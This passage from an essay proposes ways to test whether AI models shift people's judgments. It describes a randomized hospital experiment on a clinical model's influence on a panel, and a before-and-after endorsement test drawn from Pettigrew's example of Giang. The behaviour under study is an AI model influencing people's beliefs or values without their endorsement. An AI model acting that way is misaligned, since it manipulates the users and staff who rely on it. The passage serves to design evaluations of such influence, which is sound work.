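A hospital could get better evidence about its own model by collecting the panel's verdicts before anyone uses it, then choosing at random which members use it for six months. Everyone would then judge the same cases again, and once more after a few months in which nobody used the model. If both groups' verdicts moved towards the model's answers, the cause was probably something else, such as new medical guidance. If only the users' verdicts moved, the model influenced them, and the last round would show whether the change persisted. The hospital should keep the original verdicts, since without them it can't tell whether the model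 agrees with the panel because it learned from the panel or because it influenced the panel. Kanwal and Tran suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so a model that staff consult every day needs this test more than one they consult twice a year.

The experiment would measure influence but not whether people welcomed it. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and wishes he valued it a little less. He could spend more time with his friend Gail, whose balance he admires, and he expects that he would gradually adopt her outlook. If an assistant helped him change like this, it would be doing what he asked. A tester could therefore ask people beforehand which changes in themselves they would accept, ask them afterwards whether they approve, and pass only the influence they endorse both before and after.

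This would protect Bob, and probably Alice, who at the start would have been horrified by how things turned out. It would also fail an assistant that gave a committed segregationist only accurate information and good arguments, if he had said at the start that he never wanted to change his mind.
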